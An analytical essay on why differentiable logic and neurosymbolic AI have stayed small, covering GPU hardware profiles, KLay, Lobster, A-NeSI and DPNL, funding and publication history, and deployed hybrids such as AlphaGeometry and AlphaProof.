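A graphics processor runs its threads in groups that carry out the same instruction together. If a condition sends threads in a group down different branches, the group runs each branch in turn while the threads that didn't take it sit idle. Memory access is fastest when neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers. Matrix multiplication suits this design well. In logical inference, the next rule to apply often depends on the data, and the facts it needs may be anywhere in memory.

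Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, measured the effect in six neurosymbolic systems running on an Nvidia A6000, a graphics card for workstations.

| System | Task | Share of running time spent on symbolic and probabilistic work |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G | Filling gaps in a text under fixed constraints | 64% |
| AlphaGeometry | Proving geometry theorems | 64% |
| R²-Guard | Detecting unsafe content | 63% |
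| NeuroPC | Classification | 51% |
| GeLaTo | Writing sentences that must contain given words | 37% |
| LINC | Answering logic questions posed in words | 35% |

The share depends on the network as well as the logic. With a smaller language model, it rose to 69 percent for GeLaTo and 66 percent for LINC.

In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic part took 64 percent of the running time but did only 19 percent of the arithmetic. Matrix multiplication reached 97 percent of the processor's peak computing throughput, while logic operations reached 15 percent. The data needed for logic operations was in the nearest cache only 37 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for matrix multiplication, so logic operations spent much of their time waiting for main memory.

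These numbers also limit what the mismatch can explain. If logic used the processor as fully as matrix multiplication does, it would speed up by a factor of less than seven. That would be useful, but it's small compared with the growth of neural networks since 2018. However, Wan and colleagues profiled finished systems with custom code for the symbolic part, and the software for training through logic started from a much worse position.

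### KLay and the cost of neglected software

DeepProbLog and similar systems evaluate a compiled circuit one node at a time. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) cites the hardware lottery as the reason for changing this. Its method sorts the circuit into layers. In the alarm example, the circuit computes b + (1 − b)e from the probabilities of a burglary and an earthquake. The first layer multiplies (1 − b) by e and copies b, and the second adds the two results. In a large circuit, one layer can contain thousands of nodes that don't depend on one another, so the processor can compute them together.

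KLay inserts copying nodes where needed so that each layer reads only from the one directly below. It also merges duplicate parts. Each layer then takes two operations that standard neural network libraries already provide, one to fetch a list of values and one to add or multiply them in groups. Earlier hardware researchers had concluded that logical circuits were too sparse to run efficiently on graphics processors, but KLay showed that they could.

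The largest circuit in Maene and colleagues' tests had 1.1 million nodes. It came from a task in which a network must predict a valid, easy path across a map from the game *Warcraft*, divided into a 12-by-12 grid. For a single map, the node-by-node method took 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and 18.9 seconds on a graphics processor. KLay took 1.6 milliseconds, which is about four orders of magnitude faster.

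Much of that gain comes from the weakness of the baseline. When Maene and colleagues processed 128 maps together, the node-by-node method on the ordinary processor took 12.2 seconds, hardly longer than for one map. Most of that time was the overhead of visiting each node, about ten microseconds apiece, and very little was arithmetic. KLay needed 73 milliseconds for the 128 maps, so its speedup fell to about 170-fold. On random formulas, where the baselines included an evaluator written in C, KLay's speedup on large circuits was a little over tenfold. Still, the neural network also took 73 milliseconds for the 128 maps, so evaluating the logic was no longer the bottleneck on this task.

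One pass through the training data for single-digit addition took DeepProbLog 242 seconds. With KLay it took 2.1 seconds on an ordinary processor and 1.3 on a graphics processor. Reorganising the circuit and processing examples in batches therefore made training more than a hundred times faster, while the graphics processor added less than a twofold speedup. This is good evidence for the contingency explanation, though it points to neglected software more than to unsuitable chips. KLay needed no special hardware, yet it appeared six years after DeepProbLog became public.

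But the circuits themselves kept growing. KLay's circuit for addition has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers, where the tests end. If each added digit multiplies the cost by g, a speedup of s pays for

log s / log g

more digits. The last step multiplied the circuit by 80, so a 190-fold speedup pays for about 1.2 digits. A neural network gains far more from the same speedup, because the cost of a training step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A machine 190 times faster can train a network about 190 times as large on the same data. This difference explains much of why graphics processors transformed one field and would have done less for the other, even if researchers had adopted them at the same time.

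KLay also leaves compilation unchanged, the step that can take exponential time. By contrast, Derkinderen and colleagues used the program that carries from column to column to go from one digit to ten with hardly any increase in running time. That improvement came from rewriting the rules and would have worked on any computer.

### Lobster and the limits of a faster engine

Scallop, the approximate relative of DeepProbLog, ran its logic only on ordinary processors. A group that included two of Scallop's developers moved it to graphics processors with *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025). Scallop's programs are written in Datalog, a logic language closely related to database queries. For example, a program might include the rule that a path from x to z and a link from z to y make a path from x to y. Applying it amounts to joining a table of paths to a table of links. Lobster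 stores the tables column by column and compiles each rule into a few table operations that many threads can share. It tracks only the most probable proof of each fact to keep the bookkeeping for gradients manageable.

Across eight applications, Lobster was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop. For complete training runs, the speedups ranged from 1.2 to 16 times. One of the smaller speedups was on Pathfinder, where the system has to decide whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image. Lobster cut the training time on that task from 41 hours to 32. In the Scallop group's earlier tests, the rule about paths raised accuracy on Pathfinder from 71 to 87 percent, and on a harder version from 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 89 percent.

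Lobster saves only nine hours because it speeds up the logic but not the network. Its speedup on Pathfinder was larger once the network was already trained, so its engine is clearly much faster than Scallop's, and logic probably took up only a minor part of the 41 hours. This counts against the argument that slow inference kept differentiable logic small, at least for systems that use only the best proof, because inference was not what made training slow.

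Biberstein and colleagues write that Lobster makes previously infeasible tasks possible. All the tasks they trained on come from Scallop's evaluation, some in larger versions. In one, an agent learns to navigate a 5-by-5 maze and then moves to a 20-by-20 one. Lobster also predicted the folding of RNA sequences of up to 175 bases, often about a hundred times as fast as Scallop, but the network in that test had already been trained. When the researchers enlarged the mazes and images, Lobster stayed faster than Scallop but ran into what they call "some scaling challenges".

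### A chip designed for logic

Wan and colleagues went further and designed a processor, also called REASON, to sit beside a graphics processor and take over the symbolic work. Its small computing units form trees, and each unit can add, multiply or compare. The tree structure suits circuits, which combine many values into one, and solvers, which have to send each new decision to all the rules it might affect. A compiler first removes redundant parts of the logic, which reduced memory use by 32 percent on average and left accuracy almost unchanged.

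The REASON paper reports that its design completes tasks 12 times as fast as the A6000 and 50 times as fast as Nvidia's Orin NX, a small module for robots, but only 1.6 times as fast as the A100, a data-centre processor from 2020. REASON draws about 2 watts, and the A100 uses 268 times as much energy. All these results come from simulating the layout, not from a manufactured chip.

The 12-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the group's own profile, in which symbolic work took at most 69 percent of running time, for GeLaTo with the smaller language model. Removing that work would make the system about 3.2 times as fast, and the neural network still runs on the graphics processor in this design. Something other than faster logic must account for the rest, and the paper doesn't identify it.

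The chip was also tested only on existing benchmarks, with systems that had finished training. AlphaGeometry, for example, solved 83 percent of its olympiad problems both before and after the compiler's changes. A battery-powered robot that has to reason might benefit from such a chip, but these tests provide little evidence about whether training through logic could scale up.

### Changing how the cost grows

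Other researchers have tried to avoid exact inference or stop it early. In A-NeSI, van Krieken and colleagues train a second neural network to imitate the logic. The method generates random digit probabilities, samples digits from them and has the program add the digits. The second network learns to predict the sum from the probabilities. The method can generate as many training examples as needed because they don't require images. The digit reader then learns from gradients that pass through the second network instead of through a circuit.

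The second network predicts the sum one digit at a time. For 15-digit numbers, it chooses among ten options for most digits instead of among two quadrillion possible sums. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits. Van Krieken and colleagues went from 4-digit numbers to 15-digit numbers, from 4-by-4 Sudoku grids to 9-by-9 grids, and from path problems on 12-by-12 grids to 30-by-30 grids.

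Valentin and colleagues instead kept the exact search of their system DPNL but let it stop early with guaranteed bounds on the answer. In the earlier digit example, where the label is 3 and the exact answer is 0.34, the search might begin by ruling out 4 to 9 for the first image. That removes a probability of 0.1, so the answer can be at most 0.9. Next it might try 1 as the first digit. The second digit must then be 2, which confirms a probability of 0.30 and rules out another 0.30. The answer now lies between 0.30 and 0.60. The system can stop there and train on an estimate within that range, or continue until the bounds meet.

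Valentin and colleagues compared these methods on sums of longer numbers. Each cell gives the inference time per training example, with accuracy in brackets.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.48 s (91%) | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 0.030 s (91%) | 0.48 s (87%) | 6.1 s (83%) | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 0.006 s (91%) | 0.027 s (86%) | 0.27 s (83%) | 1.9 s (72%) |
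| A-NeSI, simplest version | 0.027 s (88%) | 0.017 s (78%) | 0.022 s (59%) | 0.014 s (70%) |

Exact DPNL is 16 times as fast as DeepProbLog on two-digit numbers, but adding a third digit cancels the gain. Stopping early saves more time as the numbers get longer. The 1.9 seconds at eight digits partly reflects a limit that the researchers set for each example, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 26 points between runs. A-NeSI is the only method in the table whose time doesn't grow. Its accuracy at four digits is low because it was trained only briefly. Van Krieken and colleagues had reached 93 percent with 100 passes through the data.

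A time limit can also be too short for the system to learn at all. When judging whether filled 4-by-4 Sudoku grids were valid, DPNL scored 53 percent with 0.06 seconds per example, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 82 percent with 0.07 seconds. Near such a threshold, a modest speedup could determine whether training works, so constant factors sometimes matter more than the formula for added digits implies.

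A-NeSI and DPNL can handle full-size Sudoku grids, but their accuracy is modest. A-NeSI judged 62 percent of 9-by-9 grids correctly. With a digit reader trained beforehand, A-NeSI reached 72 percent and DPNL reached 76 percent. All three results beat the 51 percent scored by a plain convolutional network, but an ordinary program could check a correctly read grid in microseconds.

*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reports two further limits of A-NeSI. Researchers must choose in advance what kinds of digit probabilities to train it on, and the tests covered only a few neurosymbolic problems. The method also avoids the growth in computation by replacing the logic engine with a neural network during training, and the rules then serve mainly to generate training data. Sutton could fairly count this as support for his argument, although a person still has to write the program.

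### Larger tasks, or the same ones faster

Researchers have mostly run the same benchmarks faster or made them longer. Valentin and colleagues' October 2026 paper came eight years after DeepProbLog, and its tests are digit addition, Sudoku and a set of 440 leaf photographs. Researchers also have not combined the different kinds of improvement. DPNL's addition tests ran without a graphics processor, and its developers mention hardware acceleration only as something others could add.

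Ordinary engineering made training through logic a hundred times faster, but the speedup has not led to a win on any large benchmark, which is some evidence against the contingency explanation. However, KLay is only two years old, and the groups working on such tools are small. Hooker cites work from 2004 that used graphics processors for matrix multiplication and neural networks, and the jump in image recognition came only in 2011 and 2012.

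The measurements only partly support the explanation that inference takes too much computation. It fits exact methods, whose computation still multiplies with every added digit. But A-NeSI had removed that growth on several tasks by 2022, and systems that keep only the best proof spend little of their training time on logic in cases like Pathfinder. If inference had been the only obstacle, these methods should have reached much larger problems by now. One possible reason they have not is a shortage of suitable tasks. Training through logic needs a problem where a person can write down the rules exactly but nobody has labelled the symbols, and such problems may be getting rarer because pretrained models can already read digits and name objects.

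Protein design is the main exception. Marra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marianne Defresne and colleagues that trained on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids. (Thomas Schiex is an author of both papers.) The training uses pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each amino acid from the others and so avoids a sum over all possible sequences. A solver called Toulbar2 runs only after training, when it searches for sequences that score well and meet the designer's requirements, such as a given electric charge or a limit on how many kinds of amino acid to use. Marra and colleagues note that purely neural methods struggle to satisfy such combinations reliably.

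The study scaled up by using a training objective that needs less computation. This objective is available only because the training data show every symbol, unlike the labels in digit addition. The study is therefore good evidence that neurosymbolic AI can handle large problems, but it does so by keeping the solver out of the training loop.

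## Historical records: funding, publications and the choices of researchers

The groups that built KLay, Lobster and DPNL are small. Advocates of neurosymbolic AI say this has little to do with the merits of the work. They say influential researchers disparaged hybrids while companies invested heavily in neural networks, and students went where the funding was. This is the social half of the contingency explanation, and it can be checked against speeches, budgets, publication counts and surveys.

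### How advocates explain the neglect

Marcus mostly blames people. In his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he describes a 2015 Stanford workshop where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared symbols to the aether, which physicists once wrongly believed carried light. Hinton later told a gathering of European Union leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like backing combustion engines in the age of electric cars. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus adds that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, called his 2018 defense of hybrids "mostly wrong" on Twitter. Marcus suspects lingering resentment from earlier decades, when symbolic researchers were dominant. He considers the campaign against symbolic methods a success because almost all research investment moved to deep learning.

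Neither essay names a hybrid project that lost its funding because of these remarks. The Nautilus essay lists IBM, Intel, Google, Facebook and Microsoft among the companies where large groups had begun to invest seriously in neurosymbolic methods. The European Union did not take Hinton's advice either. In 2020 it began funding TAILOR, a research network for integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning, with about €12 million.

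LeCun's objections also fit differentiable logic poorly. By 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning were writing in Noema that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation, which Marcus called a "monumental concession". As Marcus quotes them, they still resisted a hybrid containing "a non-differentiable symbolic manipulator", but DeepProbLog and related systems were built to avoid that. According to Scientific American, LeCun has also called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, but it is hard to see how that applies to systems that train a network by gradient descent.

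Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, explains the decline of symbolic AI without assuming that anyone was hostile to it. She told Culver (2026), in *Age of the tech empires*, how three researchers showed in 2012 that deep neural networks could recognise images more accurately than any earlier method. Google bought their company. Deep learning then improved profitable products such as translation and targeted advertising, and the profits paid for more deep learning. Graduate students switched to the kinds of network that companies wanted, and symbolic AI "just died on the vine".

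D'Avila Garcez had already blamed silos in research. In December 2025 he wrote that progress slowed because AI, after its founding in 1956, split into symbolic and neural camps with separate conferences, journals and associations. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives a general reason to regret such narrowing when it says that radical innovations, such as AlphaGo, often come from unusual mixtures of ideas.

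### Counting papers

The number of neurosymbolic papers published each year grew more than fourfold between 2020 and 2023, while spending on large neural models was rising rapidly. In a search of Google Scholar, Colelough and Regli (2025) counted 53 neurosymbolic papers in 2020 and 236 in 2023, out of 957 since 1970.

The absolute numbers depend heavily on the search. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), which used three search phrases on Google Scholar and ResearchGate, also found a peak in 2023, but with only 55 papers. Such searches miss relevant work that doesn't use the label. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) avoided this problem by having people read abstracts from leading conferences. It found a fairly even spread across four of Kautz's types and no papers on true symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine. Searches by label can also overcount, because "neurosymbolic" has become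 a buzzword and researchers now have a reason to attach it to work they would once have called something else.

Even by the higher count, only about one AI paper in a thousand was neurosymbolic in 2023, when Stanford University's AI Index recorded more than 242,000 AI publications. None of these counts separates differentiable logic from other hybrids. They also don't show whether the field stayed marginal despite its fast growth because it lacked money or because it lacked results.

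### What AI researchers say they believe

If Hinton's view had won over the whole profession, a survey of researchers should show it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. The figure on scaling in the table comes from The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of task.

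| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Minimal percentage of symbolic techniques required for human-level reasoning | 61.8% said at least 50, including 24.8% who said 75 or more; 38.2% said 25 or less |
| Importance of integrating learning and reasoning, from 1 to 7 | 76.9% chose 6 or 7 |
| What a process needs in order to count as reasoning | 77.5% chose that it can incorporate knowledge, 37.4% guaranteed correctness, 23.7% the use of a formal system and solver |
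| Whether scaling current approaches will produce AGI | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |

Only slightly more than 55 percent of respondents chose to answer the questions about reasoning, so the 61.8 percent represents about 160 people. Those with an interest in reasoning were probably more likely to answer. The meaning of "50 percent symbolic" is also unclear for an actual system, because the symbolic share could be measured by code, computation or contribution to the right answer, and each would give a different number.

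Scientific American reported that a large majority of respondents to the AAAI survey said neural networks alone would not be enough. The question was about scaling current approaches, and someone can doubt that those will reach AGI but still expect a better neural network to do so. Many respondents seem to have held this view. When the survey asked how to make AI systems more factual, the most popular of six options was research on new neural network architectures, which 73 percent rated important or very important. External fact-checking tools came second with 70 percent.

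The survey does undermine the idea that researchers had come to see symbolic methods as worthless. If many of them expected to need these methods but worked on something else, money, data or the prospect of publishing may have influenced their choices more than conviction did. That would support the contingency explanation, but AAAI did not link respondents' beliefs to their research. Its members may also favor symbolic methods more than AI researchers in general do, since the society has a long tradition of work on logic and planning. The survey was also conducted before a language model outperformed the best classical planner in 2026.

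### How much money, and for what

Public agencies and companies have funded systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning. In 2022 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, announced Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a programme that funds such systems so that engineers can check how an autonomous machine will behave. IBM backs neurosymbolic methods as a path to AGI, and in 2017 it pledged $240 million over ten years to a joint laboratory with MIT. The laboratory covers many kinds of AI, but neurosymbolic work was one of its main themes, and one of its researchers helped to build the neuro-symbolic concept learner.

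Two older symbolic projects also received substantial funding. Japan's Fifth Generation programme (1982–1992) developed logic programming languages and parallel computers to run them. Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984, is an attempt to write down common sense as logical statements, such as "a daughter is a child". The estimate of Cyc's cost below comes from Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project.

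| Spending | Purpose | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Logic programming and machines for it | $400 million |
| Cyc, from 1984 | Common-sense knowledge, written by hand | $200 million |
| IBM's laboratory with MIT, from 2017 | AI research, partly neurosymbolic | $240 million over ten years |
| TAILOR, from 2020 | Integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning | €12 million |
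| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 2019 | Large neural models | $1 billion |
| Worldwide AI spending, forecast by the research firm Gartner in 2025 | AI products and infrastructure of all kinds | $1.2 trillion |

Gartner's figure is 5,000 times IBM's ten-year pledge. It covers far more than research, but the two sides are clearly not equally funded today. Whether the funding gap explains why differentiable logic stayed small depends on when the gap arose.

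### Results first, or money first?

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained their winning image network in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Google did not buy their company until the following year. Hao tells the events in the same order, so her account explains how an existing lead grew but not where it came from. Hinton's aether talk also came later, three years after the breakthrough.

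The order of funding and success is less clear for the language models of 2020. Hao says that OpenAI planned from the beginning to scale up existing techniques, and that for years it had little to show for this. GPT-2, released in early 2019, was the first sign that large language models might be interesting. Microsoft invested its billion dollars that summer, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. The money came between a small success and a large one. Investors expected the trend to continue, and their funding helped it do so.

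Lambda, a cloud computing company, estimated that GPT-3's final training run would cost about $4.6 million at market prices, while IBM's laboratory had an average of $24 million a year. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI, so the true cost was much higher. Still, the two results that did most to turn the field towards large networks needed far smaller budgets than today's.

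Symbolic AI had generous support in both Cyc and Japan's Fifth Generation programme. The Fifth Generation had government money, specialised hardware and software designed for logic, all at once. Its machines worked, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people had a reason to buy special ones. Even with this support, the programme ended without the breakthrough in AI that it had promised.

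Cyc cost $200 million and now holds more than 25 million statements. That is about $8 per statement, and each new one costs about as much as the one before. Google's Knowledge Graph, which Cyc helped to inspire, holds more than 500 billion facts. Writing that many by hand at Cyc's price would cost $4 trillion. The comparison is rough because one general rule can replace many facts, but it shows why Sutton distrusts knowledge that people have to enter by hand. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

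Neither project is a fair test of differentiable logic, because both relied on people to supply the knowledge, while DeepProbLog needs only a rule or two and learns the rest from data. Cyc's supporters could add that $200 million over 40 years is $5 million a year, about enough for a medium-sized research group.

### Did researchers simply follow what worked?

The usual reply to Marcus and Hao is that researchers moved to deep learning because it gave better results. LeCun and Browning write that deep learning went mainstream in 2012 by "handily besting all competitors". A reader who recalled working with Lenat argued more harshly in a comment on Marcus's newsletter that symbolic AI had enjoyed half a century of hype and heavy spending with nothing to show for it. An unsigned comment is weak evidence, and "nothing" is wrong, since AAAI points to logic solvers that engineers use to verify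 hardware and software. But the commenter is right that symbolic AI was once the favoured approach.

DeepMind's record also fits the neurosymbolic reply. Evans and Grefenstette published their rule learner there in 2017, three years after Google bought the laboratory, so neither corporate money nor the hostility of famous researchers kept the idea out. DeepMind did not turn it into a large programme. The public record doesn't give the reason, but the memory limits that Evans and Grefenstette reported would have been a good one.

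In 2020, Rocktäschel and Riedel co-authored both a paper on an improved version of their neural theorem provers and the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents for a language model to read before it answers. AAAI's report describes retrieval as the second main technique for making language models factual, while the theorem provers remained a specialist subject. Since the same two people worked on both, their reputation or access to funding can hardly explain the difference. A great advantage of retrieval was that it could be added to language models that other people had already paid for.

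But good results did not always attract followers. At the end of 2021, a purely symbolic program won the NetHack Challenge, a contest based on a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. It beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1, according to the Nautilus essay. No wave of investment in symbolic AI followed. Hao's account explains this better than the claim that researchers follow whatever works, because companies had much more to gain from translation and image search than from playing NetHack.

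### A method nobody has tried at scale

Advocates of differentiable logic answer the argument from results by pointing out that no one has ever spent a billion dollars on it, so nobody can show that it would fail at that scale. The same is true of every neglected idea in computing, so this can't by itself justify the expense. Investors need some sign that the next increase in size will pay off.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that neural language models improved steadily and predictably as they grew, so anyone could estimate how well a somewhat larger model would perform. Differentiable logic has produced no comparable curve. On digit addition, KLay's 190-fold speedup made room for little more than one extra digit unless someone also rewrote the rules. The results of small trials therefore partly explain why there has been no large one.

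It is also unclear how much a large budget would help. D'Avila Garcez argues that the time has come to scale neurosymbolic AI. He proposes a cycle in which researchers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason with them, and put the results back into the network before training continues. Scaling would mean repeating this cycle more times, over more tasks, rather than building larger networks. He calls rule extraction the main bottleneck and says it may be impossible for large language models. Money could pay for more people to work on that problem, but more processors would not solve it.

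### History without a control group

We can't tell from the records how far differentiable logic would have got with a thousand times the money, but we can use them to test specific claims about what happened. They show that large budgets did not produce the breakthrough of 2012, and that hybrids did have sponsors. After 2012, neural networks' success attracted money that led to further success, so the size of today's gap is a poor measure of how much better they were at the start.

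The history of neural networks is the nearest thing to a control. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of the simplest networks, and enthusiasm cooled for more than a decade. Frank Rosenblatt, who had built the best-known early network, lost some of his research funding. Neural networks fell out of fashion again in the early 2000s. A few researchers carried on, and cheap graphics cards eventually let them show what their methods could do. Disfavour can evidently hold back a good method for a very long time, though a clear result can end the neglect within a year or two. DeepProbLog is eight years old, whereas 43 years passed between Minsky and Papert's critique and the image contest of 2012.

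## Deployed systems: where symbolic parts are used at scale

Large AI companies have built symbolic programs into some of their best-known systems, but no gradient passes through the symbolic part of any of them. A Python interpreter returns text and a proof checker returns a verdict, and neither has a derivative that could train a network. The systems differ mainly in who wrote the symbolic part and in whether a symbolic program calls the network or the network calls the program. The second difference largely determines which of Kautz's types each system belongs to.

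| System | Neural part | Symbolic part | Who wrote the symbolic part | Kautz's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | A language model that suggests extra points | A geometry engine with fixed rules | Researchers | 2, with training data as in type 4 |
| AlphaProof | A network that suggests proof steps | A tree search, the proof language Lean and its library Mathlib | Researchers and the Lean community | 2 |
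| Language model with a code interpreter | The language model | The interpreter and the program it runs | People wrote the interpreter; the model writes the program | 6, loosely |
| Claude Code | Claude | A control program, plus compilers, tests and other tools | Anthropic and the makers of the tools | 2 and 6 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Lean and Mathlib | The Lean community; the proof itself came from Levent Alpöge and Claude | 6, loosely |

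Kautz originally reserved type 6 for true symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) describes the type more loosely, as a network with a symbolic component that assists when the network invokes it. A language model with a calculator easily fits the survey's description but hardly fits Kautz's original one.

### AlphaGeometry

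AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, proves theorems about points, lines and circles. Its engine starts from the facts given in a problem and applies rules, such as those for similar triangles, until they yield nothing new. But the engine can't add to the diagram, and many proofs need a point that isn't in the problem. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side, because a line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into matching halves. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a loop in which the engine deduces everything it can and a language model then proposes a new point, until the engine reaches the goal.

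The engine also produced the language model's training data. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the researchers generated random diagrams, let the engine derive what followed, and traced each result back to the points its proof required. When a proof needed a point that the theorem didn't mention, adding that point became a training example of a useful construction. The model learned from 100 million synthetic examples and no human proofs, and the whole system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

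In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues tested an improved version of AlphaGeometry on all the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 separate problems.

| System | Problems solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini thinking model, without an engine | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry2's engine alone | 16 |
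| First AlphaGeometry, complete | 27 |
| Average gold medallist | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry2, complete | 42 |

When asked for whole proofs, AlphaGeometry2's own language model could not complete one without the engine, although most of the steps it wrote were valid. Even if each step had a 98 percent chance of being right, a 100-step proof would be free of errors only about 13 percent of the time. The general models' scores of zero were soon out of date, since their successors were solving Olympiad geometry problems by that summer.

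Symbolic methods solved many of these problems without a neural network. On the smaller set of 30 problems, the original engine combined with Wu's method, an older algebraic procedure, solved 21, only four fewer than the complete AlphaGeometry.

The hand-written part also limited which problems the system could solve. The first system's formal language could express only 33 of the 50 problems (66 percent), so at least nine of AlphaGeometry2's 42 solutions were impossible until researchers extended the language. Two of the problems that remain unsolved call for advanced techniques, such as inversion, that nobody has written into the engine. Adding such knowledge by hand is the kind of labour that Sutton warned about, but here it brought results quickly.

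Inference was feasible because the engine only has to derive facts, not add up the probabilities of alternatives. Chervonyi and colleagues also made it much faster through ordinary engineering. A new algorithm and a rewrite in C++ cut the engine's time on a set of 25 problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds, which made it practical to run the engine after every suggestion in a large search and to generate some 300 million theorems for training.

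### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, handles algebra, number theory and combinatorics. A person usually builds a proof in Lean from tactics, short commands that change the list of what remains to be proved. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) turned this into a game in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. A tree search tries the suggestions, and Lean carries out or rejects each one. The network loses one point for every tactic, so training favors short proofs.

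Before the game began, the network was trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. The game needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language, often into many variants, producing 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because each was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

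Training with rewards scales much better than training with gradients through the logic. DeepProbLog must add up the probabilities of every reading that fits a label before it learns anything from the example, whereas AlphaProof needs only one proof that Lean accepts. Finding that proof may take a very long search, but Lean can check it quickly.

More computation kept helping, as the results on past Olympiad problems show. (A TPU is Google's chip for neural networks, and the table leaves out geometry.)

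| Computation for each problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

At the two larger budgets, the system trains further on variations of the problem at hand. The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first and gains 25 percentage points. The returns diminish steeply, but a symbolic checker evidently doesn't prevent a system from using more computation, the problem that Sutton's argument would lead one to fear from hand-built parts. The main training took another 80,000 TPU-days. Hubert and colleagues concede that this is probably beyond most academic groups, which include nearly everyone who works on differentiable logic.

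With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the number theory problems and 72.6 percent of the algebra problems, but only 20.3 percent of the combinatorics problems. It could not attempt Olympiad geometry because Mathlib lacked the necessary material.

### The Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

An Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. Over three years, AI systems' scores rose from 28 to 42, and the best-known entries stopped using a formal proof system.

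| Year | Systems | Points | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together | 28 | Formal proofs of problems that experts had translated by hand |
| 2025 | Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 35 each | Proofs in ordinary language |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia | 42 each | For dots-note-3.0, a large language model working without human help |

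At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days per solution, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

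Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, welcomed the result as proof that neural networks and symbols can work together. He also called the manual translation "a kind of cheat on the input", because people had interpreted the questions for the system. The objection was fair, and the developers were already trying to automate the translation. Gemini could translate 33 of the 44 geometry problems that AlphaGeometry2's language can express.

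A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems as the contestants did, without anyone translating them first, and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limits. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) gives both scores as 35. This approach met Marcus's objection by dropping the formal half of the system he had praised.

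The perfect scores followed in July 2026. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam and had to answer by a deadline. Xiaohongshu (RedNote) submitted its solutions to the Olympiad's own graders. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored the full 42 points. The investor Didi Das then gave the same problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. That test was unofficial, but it suggests that the achievement didn't depend on one laboratory's special method.

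These results show that a language model can find Olympiad proofs without using a formal system, but they provide much less evidence about how the models learned to do so. Marra and colleagues point out that laboratories use theorem provers and proof checkers to supervise training as well as to answer questions, so a model that writes in plain English may have learned partly from symbolic feedback. The scores alone can't show how far this applies to these models.

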